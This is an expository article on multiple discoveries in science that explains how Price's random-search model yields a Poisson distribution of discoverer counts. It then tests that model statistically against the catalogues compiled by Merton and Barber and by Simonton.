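# Chance models of multiple discovery and the Poisson distribution

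## Multiple discoveries and the counts to be explained

A multiple discovery, or multiple, is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. Newton and Leibniz each created the calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each proposed evolution by natural selection. When only one person or team makes a discovery, it is a singleton. A discovery's multiplicity is the number of its independent discoverers. A discovery with a multiplicity of two, such as the calculus, is a doublet, one with a multiplicity of three is a triplet, and so on. Sociologists and psychologists have been collecting such cases for about a century. In their lists, doublets are common, triplets are much rarer, and cases with five or more discoverers are very rare. People who study science disagree about what produces this pattern, particularly whether discoveries are inevitable once conditions are right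 or are largely a matter of luck.

Writers differ on how close together in time the discoveries must be. *Multiple Discovery*, in the *Encyclopedia of Creativity* (1999), treats multiples as discoveries that are both independent and simultaneous. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also counted cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made years earlier. The choice affects the counts. De Vries, Correns and Tschermak arrived at the laws of heredity within a few months of one another in 1900, which makes a triplet. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, adds Gregor Mendel, who had published the same laws in 1866, making it a quadruplet.

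### The three catalogues

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, two sociologists at Columbia University, published the first large list of multiple discoveries in a 1922 paper called "Are Inventions Inevitable?". The list had 148 cases, and they thought they could extend it considerably, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. Kelly (2010) reports that they searched scientists' biographies, correspondence and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat (Fulton, Jouffroy, Rumsey, Stevens and Symington) and at least six people who had applied electric power to the railway.

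Compilers do not always agree on such numbers. For the steamboat, Simonton follows the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber and names Jouffroy, Rumsey, Fitch and Symington as the usual candidates. Ogburn and Thomas listed five people, including only three of these four. The steamboat can therefore count as a quadruplet, a quintuplet or, if a compiler merges the two lists, a sextuplet.

Some forty years later Merton took the subject up again with Elinor Barber. He noticed that nobody had done much with Ogburn and Thomas's list in the meantime, although the idea behind it kept recurring. By his count, Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among those who had noticed multiples and drawn the same conclusion from them, so the theory of multiples was itself a multiple. Evidence was readily available in diaries, letters, notebooks and biographies. He suspected that scientists and historians neglected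 it because people find it painful to learn that their best work is "only" a rediscovery. He and Barber collected 264 multiples, which *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) places between 1600 and 1950.

Simonton published the third list, of 579 multiples, in 1979. He studied it together with a sample of 789 scientists and inventors, because he also wanted to know how a person's eminence relates to taking part in multiples and to winning priority. Both figures come from *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of Simonton's summaries of his own papers. Li and colleagues credit him with a much larger set, 1,434 multiples from 1350 to 1990, which cannot be the list he published in 1979 because it includes later years.

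For the two later lists the split by multiplicity runs as follows.

| Multiplicity | Merton and Barber (1961) | Simonton (1979) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 449 |
| 3 | 51 | 104 |
| 4 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 264 | 579 |

The totals are secure. The splits are the ones usually quoted for these lists and carry somewhat less certainty.

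Doublets make up 68 per cent of Merton and Barber's cases and 78 per cent of Simonton's. The numbers then fall steeply, with doublets outnumbering triplets by about three and a half to one in the earlier list and by more than four to one in the later one. The lists differ more at the upper end. Merton and Barber's has 17 cases with five or more discoverers, including more sextuplets than quintuplets, while Simonton's has only eight such cases despite being more than twice as long. The average multiple has about 2.6 discoverers in Merton and Barber's list and 2.3 in Simonton's. Any explanation has to account for the steep fall, and ideally it would also help explain the few cases with the most discoverers.

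### Genius, zeitgeist and chance

The oldest explanation of discovery is genius, the view that great discoveries come from a few people with exceptional abilities. Psychologists who hold this view look for the unusual associations and dream-like imagery that set such people apart. Multiple discoveries are hard for them to explain, because if a discovery requires such rare abilities, it is odd that more than one person makes it. One can reply that Newton and Leibniz, who both discovered the calculus, were both geniuses, but this reply is less convincing for the steamboat, which had at least five inventors.

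Simonton recounts an informal experiment that supports the same point. The cognitive psychologist Herbert Simon thought that discovery is ordinary problem solving and follows a logic. At lunch on eight occasions, he told colleagues who were good applied mathematicians that he had data which an exponential function fitted at large values of a variable and a straight line fitted at small ones. He asked them for one smooth function that would cover the whole range. Within minutes, five of the eight found the formula for black body radiation, for which Max Planck won a Nobel Prize. Simon had given them the problem in its simplest form, and recognizing that there is such a problem may be most of what the discovery requires, but solving it once it has been posed does not seem to require someone of Planck's ability.

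Sociologists have mostly held that the problem arises from the zeitgeist, the "spirit of the times". Merton argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to a problem, whether because society needs a solution or because the science has reached that point. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor. They suggested, for example, that the electric railway was bound to come once the railway and the electric motor existed.

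Others went further. The anthropologist Leslie White thought that putting a boat and an engine together took no great intelligence and that an ape could do it. Kroeber wrote that Mendelian genetics came in 1900 "because it infallibly must have been discovered then", and that it could have come at no other time. But Mendel had already found its laws by 1866. Perhaps they had an audience in 1900 that they had lacked before, but that would explain when science takes up a discovery rather than when somebody can make it.

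Merton was more careful than Kroeber. He held that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had yet identified well. The record shows who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed, so we do not know how many scientists, and of what competence, are needed to make a solution highly probable within a given time. Merton therefore warned that if research funders try to avoid "wasteful duplication" by funding only one or two groups to work on a problem, a discovery that looked inevitable may no longer be so.

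The explanation by chance starts from the two quantities that Merton said were unknown, the number of searchers and the prospects of each. If many people look for something and each has a small, independent probability of finding it, sometimes nobody will succeed, sometimes one person will, and occasionally two or three will. On this view, a multiple is a coincidence, but one that should be expected when there are enough searchers. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested the Poisson distribution as the model for such counts, and Simonton adopted it.

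"Chance" here means that each searcher has only a small probability of success and that one person's success does not change the others' prospects. This can be true even if every searcher follows a strict method. Simonton also discusses serendipity at length, with Fleming's penicillin and Röntgen's X-rays among his examples, but the counts do not depend on such laboratory accidents.

In his 1979 paper, Simonton compared the three explanations in four tests, two on the distribution of multiples and two on the eminence of the people involved. Chance performed best, followed by zeitgeist. By 2004 he was arguing that discovery is a joint product of genius, zeitgeist, chance and logic, with chance first among equals.

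The steep fall in the table seems at first to favour him. If a ripe discovery were nearly certain to come to any competent person who looked for it, and many were looking, we would expect quintuplets and sextuplets to be common. But Merton supplied an answer to this for believers in the zeitgeist.

### Singletons as forestalled multiples

Merton proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons; the post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the passage. He argued that singletons need a special explanation, whereas people had treated them as normal and multiples as the curiosity. His explanation was that the first announcement stops other researchers from finishing. Suppose four groups are close to a result and one publishes it. The discovery is recorded as a singleton if the other three read the paper and turn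 to something else, or as a doublet if one of them finishes before the news arrives. We could then learn about the speed of publication from a low multiplicity, but very little about how many people would have made the discovery.

Much of Merton's evidence comes from the way scientists behave. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument as being that scientists' concern for priority shows they expect others to make the same discovery soon. In a sample of eminent American scientists, rivalry was the most commonly named motive for their work after curiosity. The followers of Saint-Simon complained as early as 1828 that men of science worked in haste and isolation, troubled by the thought of a competitor. In the 1950s, one purpose of the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange in the United States was to spare researchers the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that somebody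 else had done the work. Merton also had a rule of thumb that a biography declaring a great scientist indifferent to priority would describe a priority dispute not many pages later. Harvey Cushing, for example, wrote that the surgeon W. S. Halsted was "indifferent to matters of priority", but some twenty pages later the same book includes a letter in which Halsted says he had anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by about six years.

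This shows that scientists believe they have close rivals, but not that those rivals would have succeeded, and scientists in a race may well overestimate their competitors. Also, no singleton could ever count against the thesis, because one can always suppose that its announcement stopped a competitor from making the same discovery.

Better evidence comes from discoveries that the first discoverer did not announce. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and others later made them independently. Because no announcement forestalled the later discoverers, discoveries that would have been singletons became multiples, as Merton's argument requires. The case resembles an experiment, but it concerns only one man, who worked on questions that other chemists and physicists would also take up. It is weak evidence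 about discoveries on questions that nobody else was pursuing.

Merton used the same idea to account for genius. He thought that people who credit every basic advance to genius and people who consider geniuses dispensable disagree only because both sides have pushed their views too far. In his account, a scientist of genius is someone who makes many discoveries that, had they remained unknown, others would eventually have made again. It would have taken a considerable number of others, each making one or a few of them, so the genius's absence would have delayed science. In terms of searchers and their prospects, one genius is equivalent to a whole group. His evidence was that scientists of undoubted genius have taken part in a great many multiples.

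### The discoveries that no list contains

The table counts only discoveries with two or more discoverers. The chance explanation, however, covers all potential discoveries, meaning everything that could be found in a given period, whether or not anyone finds it. Some potential discoveries have two or more discoverers, some have one, and some have none.

No list can record the discoveries that were within reach but that nobody made, because they left no paper, patent or claimant. Most of the people who looked and failed are also missing from the record, as Merton complained. If somebody makes such a discovery fifty years later, a historian may be able to argue that it could have been made all along, but the list will give only the later date and will not show that everybody had missed it until then.

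The record contains many singletons, but Ogburn, Thomas and Merton left them out because they were collecting evidence that people duplicate one another's discoveries, and a singleton is no evidence of that. Including them would require a census of all discoveries and a rule for what counts as a single discovery. Simonton compiled something like such a census for a study published in 1975, tabulating 12,761 major contributions to nine sciences between 800 BC and 1900, more than twenty times the number of multiples in his later list. But he sorted them by field and period, not by how many people had made each one independently.

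It would also be hard to sort them this way. Two dated documents can show that a discovery is at least a doublet, but entering it as a singleton requires showing that nobody else made it, and another set of unpublished notebooks like Cavendish's could overturn the entry at any time. A cautious compiler will therefore include only the cases that documents can prove. Counts that omit whole classes in this way are called truncated counts. These catalogues omit two classes, and if Simonton's census is any guide, the singletons alone outnumber everything in the table many times over.

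## How random search produces a Poisson distribution

In *Little Science, Big Science*, Price (1963) imagined a tree with 1,000 apples to show how chance alone could produce multiple discoveries. A thousand blindfolded people each reach up and grasp one apple at random. Some apples will have one hand on them, some two or more, and some none. Each apple stands for a potential discovery and each person for a searcher, so an apple with two hands on it is a doublet, and an untouched apple is a discovery that nobody made.

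### From the binomial to the Poisson distribution

Consider a single apple. Each of the 1,000 people has one chance in 1,000 of grasping it, whatever the others do. More generally, let there be n searchers, each with a probability p of making a given discovery. Independent probabilities multiply, so the probability that k particular searchers make the discovery and the other n − k do not is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). But any k searchers will do, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways of choosing them, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The probability that exactly k searchers make the discovery is therefore

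P(k) = [n!/(k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

This is the binomial distribution. For an apple with no hands on it, it gives (999/1,000)^1,000, or 0.368.

To use the formula we need to know n and p, and for historical discoveries we know neither. The difficulty largely disappears when n is large and p is small. Write μ for np, the mean number of independent discoverers per potential discovery, and put μ/n in place of p. Rearranging gives

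P(k) = [n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)/n^k] × [μ^k/k!] × (1 − μ/n)^(n−k)

Now let n grow while μ stays the same, so that each searcher's chance shrinks as the number of searchers rises. The left-hand bracket is a product of k fractions, n/n, (n − 1)/n and so on, and each of them approaches 1. The right-hand factor approaches e^(−μ), where e is the constant 2.718…. The middle bracket does not contain n at all. What remains is the Poisson distribution:

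P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ)/k!

When n is large and p is small, the distribution depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. A thousand searchers who each have one chance in 1,000 give almost the same distribution as a hundred who each have one chance in 100. If the searchers' probabilities differ but are all small, the distribution is still close to a Poisson, and μ is the sum of the probabilities. A scientist who is ten times as likely as a colleague to make each discovery counts for ten such colleagues, much as Merton thought a genius did.

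Statisticians call this result the law of rare events, and it applies well beyond the study of multiples. *A generative model for scientific concept hierarchies*, for example, applies it to the number of older concepts that a new scientific concept extends, since there are many older concepts and the new one is unlikely to extend any particular one. A Poisson pattern in a set of counts therefore suggests many small, separate chances, but we cannot tell from the pattern what those chances consist of.

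### A thousand apples beside Merton's list

With 1,000 people and 1,000 apples, μ is 1. The probability that an apple has no hands on it is e^(−1), or 0.368, so we expect 368 untouched apples. Each later probability P(k) is P(k − 1) multiplied by μ/k, which here means dividing by k. We therefore expect 368 apples with one hand on them, 184 with two, 61 with three, and so on. Price compared these results with Merton's counts.

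| Hands on an apple, or discoverers | Apples expected out of 1,000 | Cases in Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | not recorded |
| 1 | 368 | not recorded |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

By eye, the match is very good for doublets and quadruplets and fairly good for triplets. The expected numbers are averages, and the number of apples with three hands on them would typically vary by six or seven from one picking to the next, so a gap of ten is not very surprising.

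The totals agree even better. We expect 264 apples with two or more hands on them, and Merton's list has 264 cases. This match is not evidence for anything, because the number of apples is arbitrary. A tree with 2,000 apples and 2,000 pickers would have 528 such apples, in the same proportions. Only the proportions can count in favour of the model, and they depend on μ, which Price could also choose. Still, he got this close with μ = 1, a round number he did not adjust to fit the data.

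At the bottom of the table, Merton's list has more cases than we would expect. It has twice as many quintuplets, and 11 cases with six or more discoverers where we would expect one at most. Two of the 11 have nine discoverers. With μ at 1, the tree would need nearly a million apples for us to expect one with nine hands on it. The 11 cases are easy to overlook in a comparison by eye because they make up only 4 per cent of the list. Li and colleagues, who credit the Poisson model to Merton rather than to Price, found a similar long tail in Merton's list and in three other sets of multiples, and concluded that the model was wrong.

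The 11 awkward cases did not deter Price. In their foreword to the 1986 edition of his book, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Merton and Eugene Garfield repeat a colleague's remark that Price took data "seriously -- but not too seriously". His comparison shows that blind search can produce roughly the right steep fall, but it does not settle whether the fit survives a formal test, a question Simonton took up in 1978.

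### What more searchers buy

The formula also gives the share of potential discoveries that nobody makes, e^(−μ). With as many pickers as apples, 37 per cent of the apples remain untouched. Each additional picker touches fewer new apples on average, because the newcomers are blindfolded too and often grasp an apple that somebody already holds. In the next table, a surplus hand is any hand on an apple beyond the first.

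| Pickers | μ | Apples grasped | Apples untouched | Apples with two or more hands | Surplus hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 393 | 607 | 90 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 632 | 368 | 264 | 368 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 865 | 135 | 594 | 1,135 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 950 | 50 | 801 | 2,050 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 982 | 18 | 908 | 3,018 |

Finding 95 per cent of the potential discoveries requires a μ of about 3, which means three times as many searchers as potential discoveries if each searcher finds one thing on average. Finding 99 per cent requires a μ of about 4.6. The first thousand pickers grasp 632 apples, and the second thousand add 233. The third thousand add only 85, because the other 915 reach for apples that somebody already holds. When μ is 3, more than two thirds of all successful effort duplicates other work, and 84 per cent of the discoveries made are multiples, compared with 42 per cent when μ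 is 1.

People who could see, and who agreed beforehand who should take which apple, would clear the tree with 1,000 hands. The surplus comes from searching blind, and a research funder might reasonably want to cut it. The table supports Merton's warning about such cuts, at least when searchers are scarce. Going from 1,000 pickers to 500 avoids 261 surplus hands but loses 239 apples, so nearly half of the hands removed were each adding a new apple. Going from 3,000 to 2,000 loses only 85 apples. A funder who does not know μ cannot tell from a count of duplicated discoveries alone which of these situations a field is in, because duplicates are common in both.

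### What the model assumes about research

The derivation assumes that the searchers are independent, each has a small probability of success, all the potential discoveries are equally easy to find, no news passes between searchers while they search, and somebody records every outcome. None of these assumptions is quite true of real research.

Price's apple pickers all reach up at the same moment, so none of them can learn that an apple has already been taken. Scientists, by contrast, work over years and can learn of each other's results from journals. Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, presents a model by his fellow computer scientist Ken Regan that includes time. Researchers work in isolation on an open problem, and proofs arrive at random at a constant average rate. News of the first proof takes a limited time to spread, and only a second proof found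 within that time counts as independent. If λ further proofs are expected in T years and news takes u years to spread, the expected number of rival proofs in that time is λu/T. The probability of at least one, and so of shared credit, is 1 − e^(−λu/T). This is the same calculation as for the apples, with λu/T in place of μ. If 0.5 rival proofs are expected every ten years and news takes three months to spread, the chance of shared credit is about 1.2 per cent.

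For a rougher but more realistic figure, Lipton took five theorems that two people or groups had proved at about the same time, among them the prime number theorem, which Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin both proved in 1896. On average, these problems were solved about 25 years after they were clearly formulated. If a second proof within a year counts as simultaneous, which is generous, about one prominent theorem in 25 should have shared credit. Lipton was still puzzled, because such coincidences seemed more common in the fields he knew best. If anything, one in 25 is too high for the model, because all five theorems were themselves coincidences, and in the model coincidences are more common on problems that are solved quickly.

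Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Historians call two discoverers independent if neither learned of the other's result. The Poisson distribution also requires statistical independence, which means that one person's success gives no information about anyone else's chances. In the autumn of 1984, four groups of mathematicians sent the same journal, within a few days, announcements of the same new polynomial for telling knots apart, now called the HOMFLY polynomial. The editors were satisfied that nobody had copied, and the groups published jointly. But all four took their inspiration from recent work by Vaughan Jones. A reader of Lipton's post remarked that the polynomial could easily have been found in the 1960s. Two decades without a discovery followed by four in a few days would be very unlikely if the rate of discovery were constant, but much less surprising if Jones's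 work raised everyone's chances at once.

In a comment on the same post, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that it was "obviously wrong" to treat different people's proofs as independent, because a problem often becomes approachable only when other results supply the tools. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, which became much easier after Richard Hamilton's work, although only one person eventually proved it. This objection supports much of the zeitgeist view, since it makes the chances of discovery depend on the state of knowledge. But it does not make discovery inevitable, because better tools might raise μ from 0.1 to 1 and still leave more than a third of the potential discoveries unmade.

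A believer in the zeitgeist would also reject the assumption that each searcher has a small chance of success. Suppose that only three laboratories can attempt a discovery and that each has a 90 per cent chance of making it. The binomial formula gives a triplet 73 per cent of the time, a doublet 24 per cent and a singleton about 3 per cent, and all three laboratories fail only once in 1,000 attempts. The Poisson formula with the same mean, 2.7, is badly wrong here, because it gives a probability of more than a quarter that four or more laboratories succeed when there are only three. It is therefore a poor approximation when there are only a few teams and each is likely to succeed.

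The assumption that all the apples are equally easy to reach may be the least realistic of the five. Lipton adopted it for theorems, arguing that a coincidence on an easy theorem would attract less notice. On a real tree, many hands will find the low apples and few will find those near the top, so more apples will have many hands on them, and more will have none, than a Poisson distribution with the same mean predicts. Statisticians call this extra spread overdispersion, and it is one possible reason for Merton's sextuplets and nonuplets. Differences between searchers don't cause overdispersion as long as everyone's chances remain small.

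Finally, an observer can count the hands on every apple in Price's orchard, but the historical lists are less complete. They omit the model's two largest classes, which hold 736 of the 1,000 apples, and may be incomplete even for the classes they include. Simonton concluded in 1978 that the lists may greatly understate the number of multiples, especially those with few discoverers.

Records in modern structural biology come closer to a full count. Researchers deposit almost every protein model they complete in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until they publish, so the deposits show when two teams have been working on the same protein. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reports that Hill and Stein used these records and found independent duplication for 2.9 per cent of proteins. The Poisson formula gives 42 per cent when μ is 1, and μ would have to be about 0.06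 to give 2.9 per cent. Structural biology is only one field, and its teams may avoid one another's proteins, which blindfolded pickers cannot do. But a mean that roughly fits the proportions of doublets and triplets in a historical list can evidently be far from the right mean for a field in which somebody has counted the singletons.

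## Fitting the distribution when singletons are missing

If no classes are missing from a set of counts, μ is their average. The textbook chapter *Fitting and Graphing Discrete Distributions* illustrates this with figures from the economist Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who counted the Prussian soldiers killed each year by horse or mule kicks. The chapter uses data for ten army corps over 20 years, or 200 corps-years. Nobody died in 109 of them, one soldier died in 65, two in 22, three in 3 and four in 1. That makes 122 deaths, so μ is 122/200, or 0.61. A Poisson distribution with this mean predicts 108.7 corps-years without a death, 66.3 with one, 20.2 with two, 4.1 with three and 0.6 with four, which is close to the actual counts.

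A catalogue of multiples omits the first two entries in this table, the discoveries that nobody made and those that one person made. Merton and Barber's 264 cases average 2.58 discoverers, but μ must be lower because that average excludes both groups. To estimate μ, we find the value that would produce an average of 2.58 among multiples alone.

### Matching the mean of a truncated list

Over all potential discoveries, the mean number of discoverers is μ. It is the sum of k × P(k) over every multiplicity k. Discoveries that nobody made add nothing to this sum, and singletons add μe^(−μ). Multiples must therefore supply the remainder, μ − μe^(−μ), which is the same as μ(1 − e^(−μ)). They make up a share 1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ) of all potential discoveries. Dividing what the multiples supply by their share gives their mean multiplicity, m:

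m = μ(1 − e^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ))

We know m from the list and want μ. No simple formula gives μ from m, but we can find it by trial and error. Only one value can match, because m is close to 2 when μ is tiny and rises steadily with μ. Merton and Barber's 264 multiples have 682 discoverers, a mean of 2.583. A μ of 1 gives 2.392, which is too low, and a μ of 1.5 gives 2.635, which is too high. The match is at 1.398. Simonton's 579 multiples have 1,325 discoverers, a mean of 2.288, which gives a μ of 0.764. For a Poisson distribution, the value that matches the mean also makes the observed counts most probable, so maximum likelihood gives the same estimates.

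If the lists were random samples from Poisson distributions, the standard errors of these estimates would be about 0.10 for Merton and Barber and 0.06 for Simonton. The two values of μ differ by 0.63, more than five times what sampling error would typically produce, so the lists cannot both be fair samples from the same Poisson distribution. Cases that appear in both lists would make the estimates more alike, so overlap cannot explain the difference. Either the compilers selected cases differently or the model is wrong for at least one list.

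### Expected and observed counts

To get the expected number of multiples with k discoverers, we divide P(k) by the share of multiples and multiply by the number of multiples on the list. For Merton and Barber's doublets, P(2) is 0.24146 and the share of multiples is 0.40748, so we expect 264 × 0.24146/0.40748, or 156.4.

| Multiplicity | Merton and Barber | Expected, μ = 1.40 | Simonton | Expected, μ = 0.76 |
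|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 156.4 | 449 | 441.5 |
| 3 | 51 | 72.9 | 104 | 112.4 |
| 4 | 17 | 25.5 | 18 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 7.1 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The fitted distribution matches Merton and Barber's list poorly. It predicts 23 too few doublets and 22 too many triplets, and it still predicts only two of the 11 cases with six or more discoverers. Price's unfitted μ of 1 came much closer for doublets, triplets and quadruplets.

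The largest cases are responsible, because a nonuplet adds nine discoverers to the total, and raising the mean of a Poisson distribution moves cases from the doublets into all the higher classes at once. If we fit only the doublets, triplets and quadruplets, μ falls from 1.40 to 0.97. The expected counts are then 175.9, 57.2 and 13.9, against 179, 51 and 17 in the list, a difference that chance could easily produce. Price's round number was therefore very close to the best value for most of the list. But with a μ of 0.97 we would expect only about three cases with five or more discoverers, and the list has 17.

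Fitting Simonton's list the same way gives a μ of 0.69 and expected counts of 449.0, 103.9 and 18.0, compared with observed counts of 449, 104 and 18. The statistician R. A. Fisher thought Mendel's counts of pea plants were uncomfortably close to the ratios his theory required, but it would be premature to suspect Simonton's list for the same reason. Only a limited number of whole-number splits have the same total and mean, and if the Poisson distribution were correct, roughly one list in eight would match it as closely as whole numbers allow.

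### A check that needs no fitting

Each Poisson probability is the previous one multiplied by μ/k. Multiplying the count at k by k and dividing by the count at k − 1 should therefore give μ every time, apart from sampling error. This check uses only neighbouring classes, so it works without the singletons.

For triplets in Merton and Barber's list, the calculation is 3 × 51/179, or 0.85. The result is 1.33 for quadruplets, 1.76 for quintuplets and 8.0 for sextuplets. For Simonton's list, it is 0.69 for both triplets and quadruplets, and 1.94 for quintuplets. Simonton's figures stay constant while the counts are large and then jump, whereas Merton and Barber's rise from the start.

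*Fitting and Graphing Discrete Distributions* describes a plot of these ratios against k, which the statistician J. K. Ord suggested in 1967. A level line indicates a Poisson distribution, and a rising line indicates one of two distributions that are more spread out. A falling line indicates a binomial distribution, which we would expect if only a few searchers each had a good chance of success. On this test, Merton and Barber's list is more spread out than a Poisson distribution, and neither list shows a falling line.

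The chapter also warns against trusting the plot too far. The ratios vary widely from sample to sample when the counts are small, and one odd count distorts two of them. Merton and Barber's eight sextuplets follow only six quintuplets, which produces the 8.0, and the single septuplet then brings the next ratio down to 0.88. Even the better-supported ratios are rough, with standard errors of about 0.14 for the 0.85, 0.4 for the 1.33 and 0.8 for the 1.76. The rise from 0.85 to 1.33 could by itself be an accident of sampling, but the whole climb, together with the nonuplets, is hard to explain that way.

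### Ninety-five per cent of the variance

Simonton made the formal case for the Poisson distribution in two papers. According to the abstract of the 1978 paper, the distribution "can predict almost all of the observed variation" in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. The 1979 paper applied it to his own list, as a whole and by discipline. Neither abstract gives a value for μ, any predicted counts or a test statistic. The claim about variation is easy to check against the published splits.

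The usual measure of fit is the share of variance explained. It compares the squared gaps between observed and predicted counts with the squared gaps between the observed counts and their average. For the five classes in Merton and Barber's list, the Poisson distribution with μ = 1.40 explains about 95 per cent of the variance. For Simonton's list, with quintuplets and above in one class, the fitted distribution explains 99.9 per cent. Simonton's description is therefore accurate.

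The share of variance explained is also a weak test. Three quarters of the variance in Merton and Barber's counts comes from the doublets, because there are so many more of them. Any curve that starts high and falls steeply will do well. A rule with no theory behind it, in which each class is 37 per cent as large as the one before, explains 98 per cent of the variance. The Poisson distribution misses nine of the 11 largest multiples, but this barely reduces the variance it explains, because nine is small compared with the 179 doublets.

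Pearson's chi-squared test squares the gap between the observed and expected counts in each class, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. A gap of nine cases therefore adds little to the total when we expected 156 cases, but a lot when we expected two. For Merton and Barber's list the total is 51.7, of which 38.8 comes from the class with six or more discoverers. If the Poisson distribution were correct, fewer than one in a billion lists would have a total this large.

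Variance explained and chi-squared can rank the same fits in opposite orders. Price's μ of 1 explains 99 per cent of the variance in Merton and Barber's list, more than the fitted value of 1.40 does. But its chi-squared total of 187 is far worse, because it predicts only 0.6 cases with six or more discoverers. Whether the Poisson distribution "fits" depends on whether we are asking how the typical multiple arises or if one mechanism can account for the whole list. Simonton's claim is a much better answer to the first question than to the second.

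### How pooling changes the verdict

Chi-squared has its own weakness, since a very rare class can dominate the total. *Fitting and Graphing Discrete Distributions* gives an example in which statisticians counted the word "may" in 262 blocks of text from the *Federalist Papers* and other writings by James Madison. One block contained the word six times. A Poisson distribution predicts 0.015 such blocks, so this class contributes more to the chi-squared total than all the others together. The single octuplet in Simonton's list would have the same effect if it were given its own class. With a μ of 0.76, we expect about 0.005 cases with eight or more discoverers, so the total would rise from about 6 to over 200.

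Statisticians therefore merge rare classes before they run the test. A common rule of thumb, which the chapter repeats, is that every expected count should exceed one and fewer than a fifth should be below five. The degrees of freedom here equal the number of classes minus two (one for the fixed total and one for the estimate of μ), so each merger also reduces them. The last column of the next table gives the approximate probability of a fit at least this poor if the Poisson distribution is correct.

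| List | Classes | Chi-squared | Degrees of freedom | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merton and Barber | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or more | 51.7 | 3 | below 1 in a billion |
| Merton and Barber | 2, 3, 4, 5 or more | 19.3 | 2 | 0.00006 |
| Merton and Barber | 2, 3, 4 or more | 9.8 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Simonton | 2, 3, 4, 5 or more | 6.2 | 2 | 0.046 |
| Simonton | 2, 3, 4 or more | 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 |

Pooling changes the test result for Simonton's list. When quintuplets and above form a separate class, the Poisson distribution narrowly fails at the usual 5 per cent level, but the expected count in that class is only 3.7, which is too small for the test by the rule of thumb. When the class also includes quadruplets, the distribution passes comfortably.

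The test rejects the Poisson distribution for Merton and Barber's list however we group the cases. The coarsest grouping pools all cases with four or more discoverers. The list has 34 of these and we expect 34.7, but this close match hides a shortage of quadruplets and an excess of much larger multiples. The test still rejects the distribution because the large cases raised μ, which worsened the fit for doublets and triplets. If we instead choose μ to fit the three pooled classes, the test statistic falls to about 6.8, a value that chance would exceed in fewer than one in a hundred lists.

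Comparing variances leads to the same conclusion. The variance of the multiplicities among Merton and Barber's multiples is 1.27, whereas the fitted Poisson distribution predicts 0.71. For Simonton's list the figures are 0.39 and 0.32. Both lists are overdispersed, though Simonton's only slightly. In a 1986 paper, Simonton fitted a version of the Poisson distribution in which one success can change the chance of another. He found that a success slightly raised the chance of another in all three catalogues, which also produces overdispersion, but he considered the effect too small to matter. That seems fair for his own list, but the variance in Merton and Barber's is nearly 80 per cent larger than the fitted distribution predicts.

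### A power law as the alternative

Li and colleagues preferred a power law because of the long tail. In a power law, the number of cases is proportional to k raised to a negative power. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so sextuplets and nonuplets are uncommon but not surprising.

Li and colleagues are clearly right about Merton and Barber's list. The best-fitting power law has an exponent of about −3.55 and gives expected counts of 186 doublets, 44 triplets, 16 quadruplets, 7 quintuplets and 11 larger multiples. The observed counts are 179, 51, 17, 6 and 11. Chi-squared is 1.6 for the power law and 51.7 for the Poisson distribution, and each has one adjustable parameter.

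Simonton's 1979 list gives the opposite result. The best-fitting power law, with an exponent of about −4.5, predicts 467 doublets and 76 triplets, whereas the list has 449 and 104. It also predicts about 15 cases with five or more discoverers, nearly twice as many as the list contains. Its chi-squared is 15 with two degrees of freedom, and if the power law were correct, a misfit that large would occur by chance in about one list in 2,000. Li and colleagues used the larger set that they attribute to Simonton, and its tail may well be longer. But the counts in the 579 cases on which Simonton based his argument fall off much like a Poisson distribution, not like a power law.

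So the excess of large multiples is beyond reasonable doubt in one catalogue but depends on a few cases in the other. One possible cause is that some discoveries are harder than others, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether that is the cause.

### Extrapolating to discoveries that nobody made

Once we have μ, the Poisson ratio rule also gives the expected sizes of the classes that the catalogues omit. The expected number of singletons is twice the number of doublets divided by μ, and the expected number of discoveries that nobody made is the number of singletons divided by μ. An error in μ therefore affects the second estimate more than the first. For a given number of doublets, halving μ doubles the expected number of singletons and quadruples the expected number of discoveries that nobody made.

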